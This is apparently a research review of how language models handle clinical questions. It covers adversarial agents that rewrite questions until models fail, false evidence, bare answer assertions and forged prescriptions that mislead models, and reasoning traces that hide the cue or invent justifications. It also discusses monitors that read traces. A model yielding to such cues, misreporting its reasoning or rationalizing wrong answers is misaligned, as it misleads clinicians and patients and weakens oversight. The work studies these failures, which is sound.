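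Bedi and colleagues prompted all six models to work step by step, so the chat models also wrote out their reasoning. The chat models' accuracy still fell more than the reasoning models' did, which suggests that training to reason matters here and that writing out the steps is not enough by itself. However, the models differ in much besides reasoning training, and R1's drop amounts to only six questions. The printed margins of error are also doubtful, because every bound is a multiple of 1/74, as if the calculation had used 74 questions instead of 68.

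Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching. A narrower explanation is that models have learned to avoid "none of the others" as an answer, and may avoid it even when they have reasoned soundly about the patient. Both explanations involve familiarity with exams, but the second would matter less in a clinic, where questions don't come with a list of options.

### Questions written to trap a habit

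*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC, a set of 100 new questions in which the habitual answer is wrong. Psychologists call fixation on a familiar solution the Einstellung effect. In one question, a patient on a blood thinner becomes less alert, which would normally suggest a brain bleed and call for an urgent scan. But this patient has anencephaly and, as the question describes it, no brain at all, so a brain bleed is impossible and the right choice is to gather more information.

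A later paper on the same questions sets out the logic. A cue *C* (the blood thinner) suggests a hypothesis *H* (the bleed) by rule of thumb. Background knowledge *K* and a blocking fact *B* (the missing brain) together rule it out:

*K* and *B* imply not-*H*.

The model fails if it acts on the rule of thumb despite *B*. To ensure that wrong answers reflected inflexibility and not ignorance, Kim and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate.

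Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models scored 52% (DeepSeek-R1), 50% (DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 48% (OpenAI's o1). R1 and V3 share a pretrained model, so the comparison between them is the most informative, and it shows almost no benefit from reasoning training. On a question about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 recommended measuring it again on the forehead with a specialised cuff that does not exist. R1's reasoning trace contained the same false claim. Both models followed the usual advice to recheck a doubtful reading, but invented a fact to make that advice workable.

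By January 2026 the best models had caught up with physicians. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to newer models at their highest reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and neither it nor GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from physicians. But the study included only five physicians, so the human average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%, and the study could easily miss a difference of several points.

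Shidara and colleagues also report that the top five models correctly and consistently answered 55% to 70% of the 20 questions that most physicians missed. Physicians scored 36% on those questions, largely because the researchers chose ones that physicians had got wrong. Outscoring physicians on this subset is therefore little evidence of better judgement. In the earlier study, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the same 20 questions but scored well below physicians overall.

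Scores on this test have improved since 2025, but the cause is uncertain. The newer models differ from the older ones in size and training data as well as reasoning, and the questions are public, so some models' training data may have included them. Just over half of the questions also include an option to seek more information. A model that had only become more likely to choose that option would gain marks wherever it is the right answer.

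Strong reasoning models can still reason their way to the habitual answer. *MedEinst* (2026), which tests the same effect with altered diagnostic cases, used GPT-5 to classify the failures of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-5 itself. Human experts agreed closely with the classifications they checked. Sometimes the reasoning never mentioned the decisive finding, and sometimes it mentioned the finding without testing the favoured diagnosis against it. Advanced models such as GPT-5 also invented mechanisms to make contrary evidence fit, which is post-hoc rationalization even though there was no user to please.

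### An attacker that keeps trying

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a preprint by Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), describes DAS, a set of AI agents that keep altering a question until the model gets it wrong, for up to five rounds. The researchers tested 15 models, plus o3-mini for the MedQA part, and tested each model on 100 questions it had already answered correctly. The agents could remove the right option, reverse the question, double the number of options, add irrelevant sentences, set a vital sign or laboratory value to an impossible level, or add a misleading cue such as an appeal to authority. They chose each change based on the model's earlier answers.

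The median model lost 94% of its correct answers. The rate was 98% for open models and 86.7% for proprietary ones, and even the most robust, o4-mini, lost 69%. These figures are much higher than MedMisBench's average of 51.5% partly because the attacker can try again. If each round had the same independent chance *p* of success, the rate after *n* rounds would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the rounds were independent, a 43% chance of failure in each would produce a 94% failure rate over five rounds, and o4-mini's 69% would correspond to 21% per round. Nearly all the models failed within three rounds, which would need about 61% per round. The rounds are not independent, because the agents adapt and combine their changes, but the calculation shows why a doctor would not see a 94% error rate on a single altered question.

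Reasoning models did somewhat better. The test began with a mild change, telling models that more than one option could be correct. DeepSeek-R1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini stayed above 90%, while the scores of Gemma 3, MedGemma and Llama 4 Scout dropped by more than 35%. Under the full attack, o4-mini and R1 avoided the rapid failures seen in the other models, but o3 and o3-mini did not, despite their reasoning training.

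DAS mixes changed wording with misleading cues, so its overall rate can't show which of the two a model resists. Reversing the question, for instance by asking what is not the best treatment, was the most effective single change and overturned 60% of answers on average. That change contains no false claim, so much of the fragility comes from wording alone. The problem also extended beyond exams to open-ended HealthBench conversations, where in 76% of cases the agents made the six best models violate criteria they had previously met.

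### Reading patient records

Patient records are longer and messier than exam questions, and many tasks involve finding information in them rather than inferring a diagnosis. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 such tasks in nine languages, using health records, case reports and online consultations. Each model did the tasks once when told to give only the answer and once when told to work step by step.

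Step-by-step prompting lowered the average scores of 82 of 95 models (86.3%). GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1. Weaker models generally lost more. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points.

Wu and colleagues offer several explanations. In the four models they examined closely, losses were larger when the reasoning was longer. Scores for direct answers to the same items fell much less, so item difficulty does not fully explain the pattern. Losses were smaller when the reasoning kept to medical concepts in the record. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. An audit by o3 found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and in 23% to 28% of that of the other three models. A clinician who checked a sample of the audit also noticed old conditions treated as current ones.

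Some of the loss may come from responses that could not be scored. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time under step-by-step prompting, which implies that other models often failed to give one.

The headline result is also about a prompt, so it does not show that models trained to reason read records badly. The study's full results include Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and on, so each model can be compared with itself in both modes. The table gives average scores for the five larger models, and the number after "Qwen3" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

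| Model | Thinking off, answer only | Thinking off, step by step | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |

With the answer-only prompt, thinking mode raised every model's score on reading patient records by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Adding the step-by-step instruction while thinking mode was on lowered scores by 1.5 to 6.5 points.

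The benefit may depend on how a model learned to reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained on R1's reasoning, showed no gain over Llama-3.3-70B on patient records, scoring 39.8 against 39.9 with the answer-only prompt. Comparing these two models would have improved MedOmni-45°.

### Revising a judgement as the record grows

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested how including a model's earlier estimate in its input affects its next one. The study used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a mechanical ventilator. At intervals during the first day, a model estimated each patient's risk of needing ventilation within 24 hours, either from the current data alone or with its previous estimate included.

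Giving the model the previous estimate made the new one worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. The current data already covered the previous 24 hours, so the previous estimate added little new information.

The earlier number in this experiment works much like a misleading cue, even though nobody argues for a wrong answer. In MedOmni-45°, by contrast, references to a model's prior response rarely changed its final answer. The results may differ because of how they were measured, since a shift of several points in an estimate can be too small to change a multiple-choice answer.

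The main model, Qwen3-8B, also responded more strongly to bad news than to good news. Strong signs of worsening breathing raised its estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. This was partly because low estimates have more room to rise, but a difference remained after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for that. A model with this bias would be slow to lower its estimate when a patient is recovering. Warning Qwen3-8B that the earlier estimate might be wrong slightly reduced that estimate's influence but made the model's predictions less accurate.

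These models were already poor at the task. Qwen3-8B ranked patients barely better than chance, and relying on a supplied figure makes more sense when a model's own estimate of the risk is poor. Seeing earlier estimates increased the average error in all eight models tested, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The experiments compared model families and sizes but not reasoning settings, so they did not test whether longer reasoning would reduce the influence of the earlier figure.

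Reasoning models have been tested on script concordance tests, which measure a similar skill. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or action, then adds a piece of information and asks how much more or less appropriate this makes the diagnosis or action. Answers earn marks for agreeing with a panel of experts, who sometimes think the new information changes nothing.

McCoy and colleagues built a benchmark of 750 such questions and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by the chat model GPT-4o at 63.9%. The reasoning models o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.2%, 55.5% and 52.1%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The preprint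 of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes o1-preview's lower score than GPT-4o as surprising, since o1-preview does better on other medical benchmarks.

Reasoning models lost marks by choosing extreme answers too often and by reacting to information that should have made no difference. Their training may contribute, because a reward for reaching the one correct answer, like the one DeepSeek used for R1, gives a model no practice in concluding that a new fact changes little. But o3, also a reasoning model, ranked first, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily have this effect.

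### What clinicians thought of the advice

Exams and script concordance tests both give a list of answers to choose from. In practice a doctor needs a plan, and another doctor has to judge it. In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three senior surgeons wrote 15 difficult scenarios with reference answers. Five other surgeons then rated responses from five models on ten yes-or-no criteria, without knowing which model had written them. They rated each response twice, first unaided and then after seeing the reference answer.

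On a scale from 0 to 1, the median scores were 0.896 for o1, 0.854 for o3-mini-high, 0.792 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.667 for GPT-4. A medical-specialised model scored lowest. The average difference between o1 and GPT-4 was 0.106, smaller than the difference between their medians, and GPT-4 is also the older model. The ranking still supports the view that reasoning models write better plans for complicated cases.

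Safety was the weakest of the ten criteria. Surgeons judged only 51% of the models' responses satisfactory on patient safety, and only 60% of o1's. In one scenario, four of the five models recommended a heart valve ring of 30 to 32 mm when the reference answer was 36 to 38 mm. At least two of those four must have been reasoning models. They supported the wrong size with step-by-step calculations that made it look credible.

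Surgeons often missed such errors at first. After seeing the reference answers, they changed 7.6% of their ratings from yes to no and 2.6% from no to yes. Leon and colleagues call the yes-to-no changes overacceptance, although some surgeons may have deferred to the reference. The overacceptance rate was lowest for o1, so these results don't suggest that reasoning models' mistakes were harder to spot. The surgeons agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, so the overall ranking is more reliable than any single rating.

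*First, do NOHARM* examines harmful advice across a wider range of medicine. Its latest version tests 20 recent models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools did best. The benchmark also includes 1,000 variants of its 100 cases, in which physicians changed details without changing the right course of action. Every model did worse on the variants, so 2026 models are still sensitive to such changes, even in realistic cases. The clinical tools' performance fell less than the general models' did, which suggests that access to sources can make advice more consistent.

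The same paper reports a randomised study of 101 physicians, who wrote better plans with AI assistance than without it. They often left out good recommendations the model made, and they scored below many of the models working alone. Leon and colleagues' surgeons made the opposite error, but those surgeons were rating finished answers, while these physicians were deciding what to include in their own plans.

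Two broader studies report different but compatible results on how reasoning models cope when information is scarce. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview scored 67% on emergency patients at triage, against 50% to 55% for two attending physicians. By admission, with the full workup, the gap was no longer significant. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, accepts that this experiment was well designed but objects that the study's other five experiments compared the model with physicians who had seen different cases. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* reports that the 21 models in the second study name final diagnoses well but struggle at the start of a case. Both results can hold because a model can do worse with little information than with a full record and still do better than a doctor who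 has equally little. According to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*, reasoning models outperformed the others in the 21-model study, but only modestly.

### From altered wording to misleading cues

Reasoning training seems to help most when a question contains everything needed to reach one definite answer in several steps. *MediQAl*, a set of French medical questions, supports this. On questions with a single correct option, non-reasoning models scored 5.5 points lower when the question required reasoning than when it tested understanding, while reasoning models scored only 2.2 points lower. On open-ended questions, the difference was more than 7 points for both kinds of model. The script concordance results also fit this pattern, since those questions ask for a degree of confidence and experts may reasonably differ.

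Altered questions are easy to produce, but models' performance on them did not consistently match their resistance to misleading cues. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most robust model in DAS, and it lost almost no accuracy when Thapa and colleagues started its response with a wrong answer. GPT-4o lost at least 26 points when Bedi and colleagues removed the right option, yet it resisted the cues in MedOmni-45° better than any open model. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched physicians on mARC, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the most easily misled of the four commercial models in MedMisBench.

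Robustness to altered wording also probably transfers only partly to resisting misleading cues. In mARC, the question contains the fact that rules out the habitual answer, so a model can find it by reading carefully. A false guideline, like the invented thresholds in MedMisBench, may contradict nothing in the case. Robustness to altered wording is therefore better evidence that a model will resist cues the case contradicts than that it will resist cues it could reject only with outside knowledge.

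## What the written reasoning reveals about a misled answer

A model may follow a false guideline if it cannot refute it from the question alone. If the model shows that its answer depends on the guideline, a doctor could then check the guideline. A reasoning-enhanced model could therefore be misled as often as another model and still be safer, but only if it mentions the guideline where someone will read it and that reader can act on it.

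The most direct test is *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, which Robin Linzmayer and Noémie Elhadad of Columbia University released in September 2026. They followed misleading cues from the question through the reasoning trace to the visible response.

### Assertion against evidence

Linzmayer and Elhadad took 8,627 exam questions from MedMisBench and asked each in five versions. One had no cue. The other four each added a sentence after the options: false evidence for a wrong option, true evidence for the right one, a bare assertion of the wrong option, or a bare assertion of the right one. In one question, the false evidence misdescribed how bile drains from a segment of the liver, and the matching assertion was "The correct answer is D." If the evidence was attributed to a patient or a guideline, so was the assertion.

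Three models each answered every version once, giving 129,405 answers. R1-14B is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. Full reasoning traces are available for R1-14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only the response is available for GPT-5.4, which was run at medium effort.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Chose the false option, no cue | Accuracy, false evidence | Chose it, false evidence | Accuracy, false assertion | Chose it, false assertion |
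|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 47.4% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 62.8% | 13.4% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.4% | 8.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 29.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 5.2% | 65.3% | 21.5% | 44.0% | 48.6% |

The bare assertion misled every model more than the fabricated evidence did, and the gap was widest for the most accurate model. Perhaps a model that knows more medicine can recognise a false clinical claim, but "The correct answer is D" contains no clinical claim to check. The sentence also looks like an answer key, so some models may have treated it as part of the task. *Talked Out of the Truth* found a similar pattern in questions about images, where a flat statement of the wrong answer changed 58% of correct answers on average and an appeal to authority changed 45%.

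The source of an assertion mattered as much as it had in MedMisBench. An assertion attributed to an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the false option 71 percentage points more often than with no cue. The increase was 53 points for an assertion without a source and only 4 points for one from the patient.

Some answers change by chance. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured this by asking R1-14B the same questions again without a cue, which MedOmni-45° had not done. On 444 questions that the model had first answered correctly, 20.5% of the repeat answers were wrong, but only 5.2% were the option that the cues favoured. That share rose to 69.4% with false evidence and 86.0% with a false assertion. An attack success rate from a single run therefore includes a good deal of chance variation, at least for a small model, but chance explains little of the movement towards the favoured option.

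The prompt also seems to matter. False evidence overturned 19.3% of GPT-5.4's correct answers in Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, compared with 36.1% in MedMisBench at the same reasoning effort. The study left out about a fifth of the benchmark's questions, but that could explain the gap only if false evidence had overturned well over three-quarters of GPT-5.4's correct answers to those questions. A more likely cause is the study's different prompt, which told the model to think step by step.

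### What the trace and the response disclose

To measure disclosure, Linzmayer and Elhadad used 1,153 questions in which the false evidence was an unsourced reinterpretation of one of the patient's findings. They used GPT-4.1 to check whether any sentence restated the false claim or referred to the assertion. A person labelled 100 examples without seeing GPT-4.1's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 97.

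The traces mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the cue, but the visible responses mentioned it in 7% to 90%.

| Model | Response mentions false evidence | Response mentions false assertion |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 13% |

These figures include answers in which the model resisted the cue. For safety, it is more useful to know how often a misled answer shows what misled it, which we can estimate from the published counts. When false evidence misled a model, its response restated the claim more than 80% of the time. When an assertion, the more damaging cue, misled it, the response mentioned the assertion only about 10% to 23% of the time.

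The figure for evidence is also less reassuring because a response counted as disclosing the cue even if it repeated the false claim as the model's own knowledge. A specialist might notice the mistake, but a patient would see a confident medical statement with no sign that it came from the prompt.

A response that mentions no cue is hard to interpret too. GPT-5.4 chose the false option in 61% of the responses that left out the assertion, but in only 2% of those that left out the false evidence. A reader who doesn't know what was in the prompt can't tell which rate applies.

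In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three other closed models 100 MedQA questions with a hint naming a wrong option. ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint 51% of the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

### When the trace never mentions the cue

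A trace can carry a cue's influence without mentioning it. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this on 40 traces from R1-14B, 20 for each kind of cue, that ended in the false option and never referred to the cue. They used only questions where the cue raised the model's rate of choosing the false option by more than 20 percentage points, measured over ten attempts with the cue and ten without. For each trace, they then:

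1. cut the trace after a certain number of sentences
2. attached the part they had kept to the same question without the cue
3. let the model finish the reasoning and answer, 30 times
4. recorded how often it chose the false option
5. repeated the process with cuts four sentences apart.

Because the model no longer sees the cue, any increase in the false answer must come from the partial reasoning. Suppose that R1-14B, given the question about the young man with chlamydia, chooses syphilis in 1 of 30 attempts when it starts from nothing. If it chooses syphilis in 18 of 30 after reading the first third of a misled trace, that third already carries much of the influence, even if it never mentions anyone's suggestion. (These numbers are invented.)

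For a trace of *N* sentences, let *p*(*i*) be the share of the 30 answers that choose the false option after the first *i* sentences. The point at which the cue has taken hold is

the smallest *i* ÷ *N* for which *p*(*i*) ≥ 0.5.

The median was 0.35 for fabricated evidence, about a third of the way through the trace, and 0.72 for an assertion. Averaged over all the cuts in a trace, the typical rate of false answers was 56% with fabricated evidence and 24% with an assertion. Fabricated evidence seems to distort the reasoning from early on, while an assertion seems to leave much of it intact and change the conclusion.

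They also ran the test in reverse, using 40 other traces that resisted the cue without mentioning it. They attached partial traces to the question, with the cue still present, and measured how quickly the false answer faded. It fell to half of the attempts after 29% of the trace when the cue was evidence and 55% when it was an assertion. Even with the complete trace, R1-14B still chose the asserted option in a median of 28% of attempts, compared with 3% when the cue was evidence.

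The experiment covers one small model and a few traces, which are unusual because R1-14B mentioned the cue in most of its traces. It also has no comparison with traces written without a cue. Models may normally settle on an answer late in their reasoning, which would account for part of the late rise for assertions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The results fit that argument, because these 40 traces did help to produce the answers. But a doctor reading one of the traces would not have learned why the reasoning went wrong.

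### Why disclosure rates differ between studies

The cue appears in 81% to 98% of traces, which makes them appear far more transparent than early results suggested. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, tested models on general-knowledge and science questions. According to *Lie to Me*, hints that influenced the model were mentioned in its traces only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it.

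*Lie to Me* itself measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. It gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and its judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

The choice of judge alone can change the result, as *Lie to Me* found with two methods. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined where those methods disagreed on the same 10,276 answers. The paper also added a third method, a simple search for set phrases, which found acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces. The largest disagreement concerned a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The phrase search backed by a panel of models found acknowledgement in 97.3% of these traces, while Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 53.9%. Almost all of them mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that the reasoning did not depend on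 the professor's opinion. Changing the judge also moved one Qwen model from first to seventh among the 12 models. Linzmayer and Elhadad's judge accepted any mention or restatement, so their trace figures are comparable with those from the more lenient methods.

How often traces acknowledge a cue also depends on the type of cue. By Sonnet's judgement, traces acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time but a claim about the model's own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Models tested in MedOmni-45° also very rarely disclosed a supposed prior answer. *Lie to Me* cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

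The largest differences come from which text the researchers read. Young (2026, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*) searched the traces and responses of the same 12 models separately for words related to the hint. Among answers that followed a wrong hint, 32.4% had such words in both places, 55.4% only in the trace, 0.5% only in the response and 11.8% in neither. Such words in the trace don't always prove disclosure, because one of the search terms for the prior-answer hint was "consistent", which is common in ordinary clinical reasoning.

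For gpt-oss-120b, the rate of mentioning the cue was 93% in the trace and zero in the response. The response rate was zero mostly because the response was a single letter, so asking for an explanation might have raised it. When Linzmayer and Elhadad told the same model to think step by step, some of its responses mentioned the cue.

An explanation can also be worse than none. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained a medical reason for the right option, but its response supported the hinted option with an argument about dilute urine that was not in the trace. A doctor reading only the response would have seen a plausible mechanism and no sign of the hint.

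Reasoning-enhanced models seem to disclose more than ordinary chat models. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite a 2025 study by Chua and Evans that found this for general questions, and QwQ's lead over GPT-4o in MedOmni-45° is consistent with that finding. However, the advantage is mostly in the reasoning trace, so it is of little help to someone who sees only the response.

### Correct reasoning and a wrong answer

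Even a full trace may not match the answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged Qwen3-32B's answers up to eight times in a row, with its thinking mode on and off. In one example, the model correctly answered a question about where tonsil tissue lies, and the user asked, "Are you sure?" The model worked through the question again in its trace and reached the right option, C, but its response gave D.

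On one set of general-knowledge questions, the model gave in on 12.0% with thinking on and 30.1% with it off. At the first wrong answer, the reasoning still reached the right option in 50.7% of cases with thinking on and 12.8% with it off. Li and colleagues conclude that thinking creates this gap between reasoning and answer. Multiplying the rates to get shares of all questions is more favourable to thinking, and suggests that it mainly reduced failures of reasoning. Wrong answers in which the reasoning also failed to reach the right option fell from about 26% of questions to 6%, while wrong answers with correct reasoning rose from about 4% to 6%.

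A mismatch between the trace and the response could serve as a warning, but it can't easily be used to correct the answer. When Li and colleagues regenerated answers to match the trace's conclusion, accuracy fell on both sets of multiple-choice questions, because a trace written under pressure often contains the user's wrong option as well as the right one.

*Talked Out of the Truth* found that when a model's answer yielded to a user's false claim, its reasoning usually did too. This result may differ from Li and colleagues' partly because its judges looked for signs of conceding to the user, while Li and colleagues looked for the option that the trace finally reached. In a further experiment, *Talked Out of the Truth* replaced a misled trace with the same model's correct reasoning from before the pressure, and left the user's false claim in place. This restored the right answer in 79.2%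 of cases on mathematics problems but in only 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images.

Reconsidering an answer under pressure may not help either. Ping and colleagues found that models gave in more often when their traces included a review of their own earlier answer. The traces contained closer scrutiny of fabricated sources when the user presented them after the model had answered, and with that timing the sources also made models less likely to give in. These are correlations, so the extra scrutiny may not have protected the answer.

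### Rejecting a forged document

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a model's stated objection may be worth little. The study tested four small open models on 400 yes-or-no questions about real medical scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed up to ten times. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a forged prescription with the wrong answer in its diagnosis field.

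When the prompt didn't warn them that the documents were synthetic, the models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers. In 915 of the 3,232 conversations with the prescription attached, the models explicitly rejected the prescription while they still had the right answer. They later changed their answer in 40% of those 915 conversations. That rate was 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

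Sometimes a model rejected the document and adopted its answer in the same reply. Asked about a scan that showed two kidneys, Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched to the prescription's answer while writing that the prescription did not change what the scan showed. This happened in 116 of that model's 715 changed answers. The required format may have contributed, because the models had to answer before giving one sentence of reasoning, so the reasoning could not guide the answer in that reply. The format does not explain why models rejected the document in one reply and adopted its answer several replies later.

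The forged prescription's effect varied. When the user insisted without claiming any authority, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 45.9% of its correct answers without the prescription and 89.6% with it. When the user cited radiologists, the prescription lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share from 77.7% to 50.9%, perhaps because the obvious forgery prompted the model to re-examine the scan. The document carried placeholder names, so a realistic one might not have that effect. Ahmed and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the models wrote one-sentence explanations instead of long reasoning traces.

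### Who can read the trace

Few doctors will read thousands of words of reasoning to check each answer, but another model could. Linzmayer and Elhadad had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced an answer. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of misled answers from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces and wrongly flagged 5% of uncued answers. From the visible responses, it caught at most 32% for any model. They wrote the guidance after studying the same data, so performance on new cases may be lower.

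These results can be used to test whether openness can compensate for being easier to mislead. The table shows the reviewer's detection rates applied to the 1,153 questions used to measure disclosure.

| Model and text reviewed | Cue | Misled, per 100 questions | Missed by the reviewer, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trace | False evidence | 47 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4, response | False evidence | 21 | 17 |
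| gpt-oss-120b, trace | False assertion | 74 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4, response | False assertion | 64 | 52 |

The cues misled gpt-oss-120b more often than GPT-5.4, but fewer of its misled answers went undetected. On these questions, a model that is easier to mislead can therefore be safer if a reviewer reads its reasoning trace. That advantage depends on how common misleading cues are. Every question in the table contains one, and without them GPT-5.4 was 12 points more accurate. If only 10 answers in 1,000 were misled, the reviewer would catch about 8 of them and raise about 50 false alarms.

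OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full reasoning traces of their leading models from customers, so a hospital that uses these models through the companies' services can't check those traces. The companies still can, and OpenAI's August 2026 plan for containing its next model relied on monitors that read them.

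## General-purpose against medical-specialised models

A hospital that wants to read full reasoning traces can run an open model on its own computers, and developers have given many open models extra training in medicine. The evidence on how this training affects accuracy is fairly good, because researchers have compared medical models with the general models they were built from. In models from 2023 and 2024, medical training usually brought no clear gain, but it raised the MedQA score of Google's more recent MedGemma by at least 10 points. Its effect on resistance to false claims is much less certain, because the tests so far compare models that also differ in size, age and accuracy.

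### The same model with and without medical training

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with the general-purpose models they were built from. Most of the developers had trained the general-purpose model further on biomedical text, such as research articles, and some had added exam questions or conversations. Each medical model has the same size and design as the model it was built from, so any difference between the two comes from the extra training.

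Jeong and colleagues tested nine families of medical models, including two that read images, more strictly than the developers had. The original papers on three of the families did not compare the medical model with its parent, and no original paper on any of the nine tested whether an improvement could be due to chance. Jeong and colleagues did test this, and chose the best prompt for each model separately from up to 110 combinations of wording and worked examples. Using one prompt chosen to suit the medical model, and ignoring chance, had made medical training look more useful than it was.

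The table gives the share of comparisons in which the medical model did significantly better or worse than its parent.

| Questions | Examples in the prompt | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

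The last row looks the worst for medical models, but it contains only 30 comparisons, of which they lost 17.

Many of the losses on knowledge questions were due to the form of the models' answers rather than a lack of knowledge. The scoring required an exact match with the right option, so a model that listed several options lost the mark. When Jeong and colleagues forced the models to choose an option letter, the medical models did worse in only 14.6% of comparisons, with or without examples, and about 70% showed no clear difference. The extra training seems to have weakened some models' ability to answer in the required form while leaving their medical knowledge largely unchanged.

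On clinical notes, without examples in the prompt, the medical models Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B outperformed their base model, Llama-2-70B, on seven and six of eight datasets respectively, and neither did worse on any. Llama-2-70B had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas both medical models were trained on conversations as well as medical text. Their gains may therefore come from learning to answer questions rather than from the medical text. OpenBioLLM-70B, which was built from a chat model, outperformed that model on none of the eight datasets and did worse on two. Surgeons also ranked OpenBioLLM last in the cardiac surgery study.

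Jeong and colleagues tested whether medical training gives a hospital a better starting point for its own fine-tuning. They fine-tuned medical models, and the general-purpose models they were built from, on the training questions for each dataset. The medical models scored an average of only 1.6 points higher on medical knowledge and had no consistent advantage on clinical notes.

### MedGemma and its parent

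MedGemma gained more from medical training than most of those models did. Google Research and Google DeepMind built its 27-billion-parameter text version from Gemma 3 27B without further pretraining on medical text.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| MedMCQA | 62.6% | 74.2% |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 15.7% | 25.7% |
| Simulated consultations based on hospital records | 35.2% | 46.0% |
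| Questions about synthetic patient records | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 67.5% | 60.2% |

The first two rows somewhat overstate MedGemma's advantage. Google trained it on questions from both exam datasets, and its scores there used "test-time scaling", or extra computation while answering, which Google does not list for Gemma 3. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives lower scores for a version of MedGemma 27B that also accepts images: 85.3% on MedQA, 70.2% on MedMCQA and 21.8% on the MedXpertQA text questions. All three are still well above Gemma 3's. The gain on MedXpertQA is the most convincing, because Google did not use any MedXpertQA questions in training.

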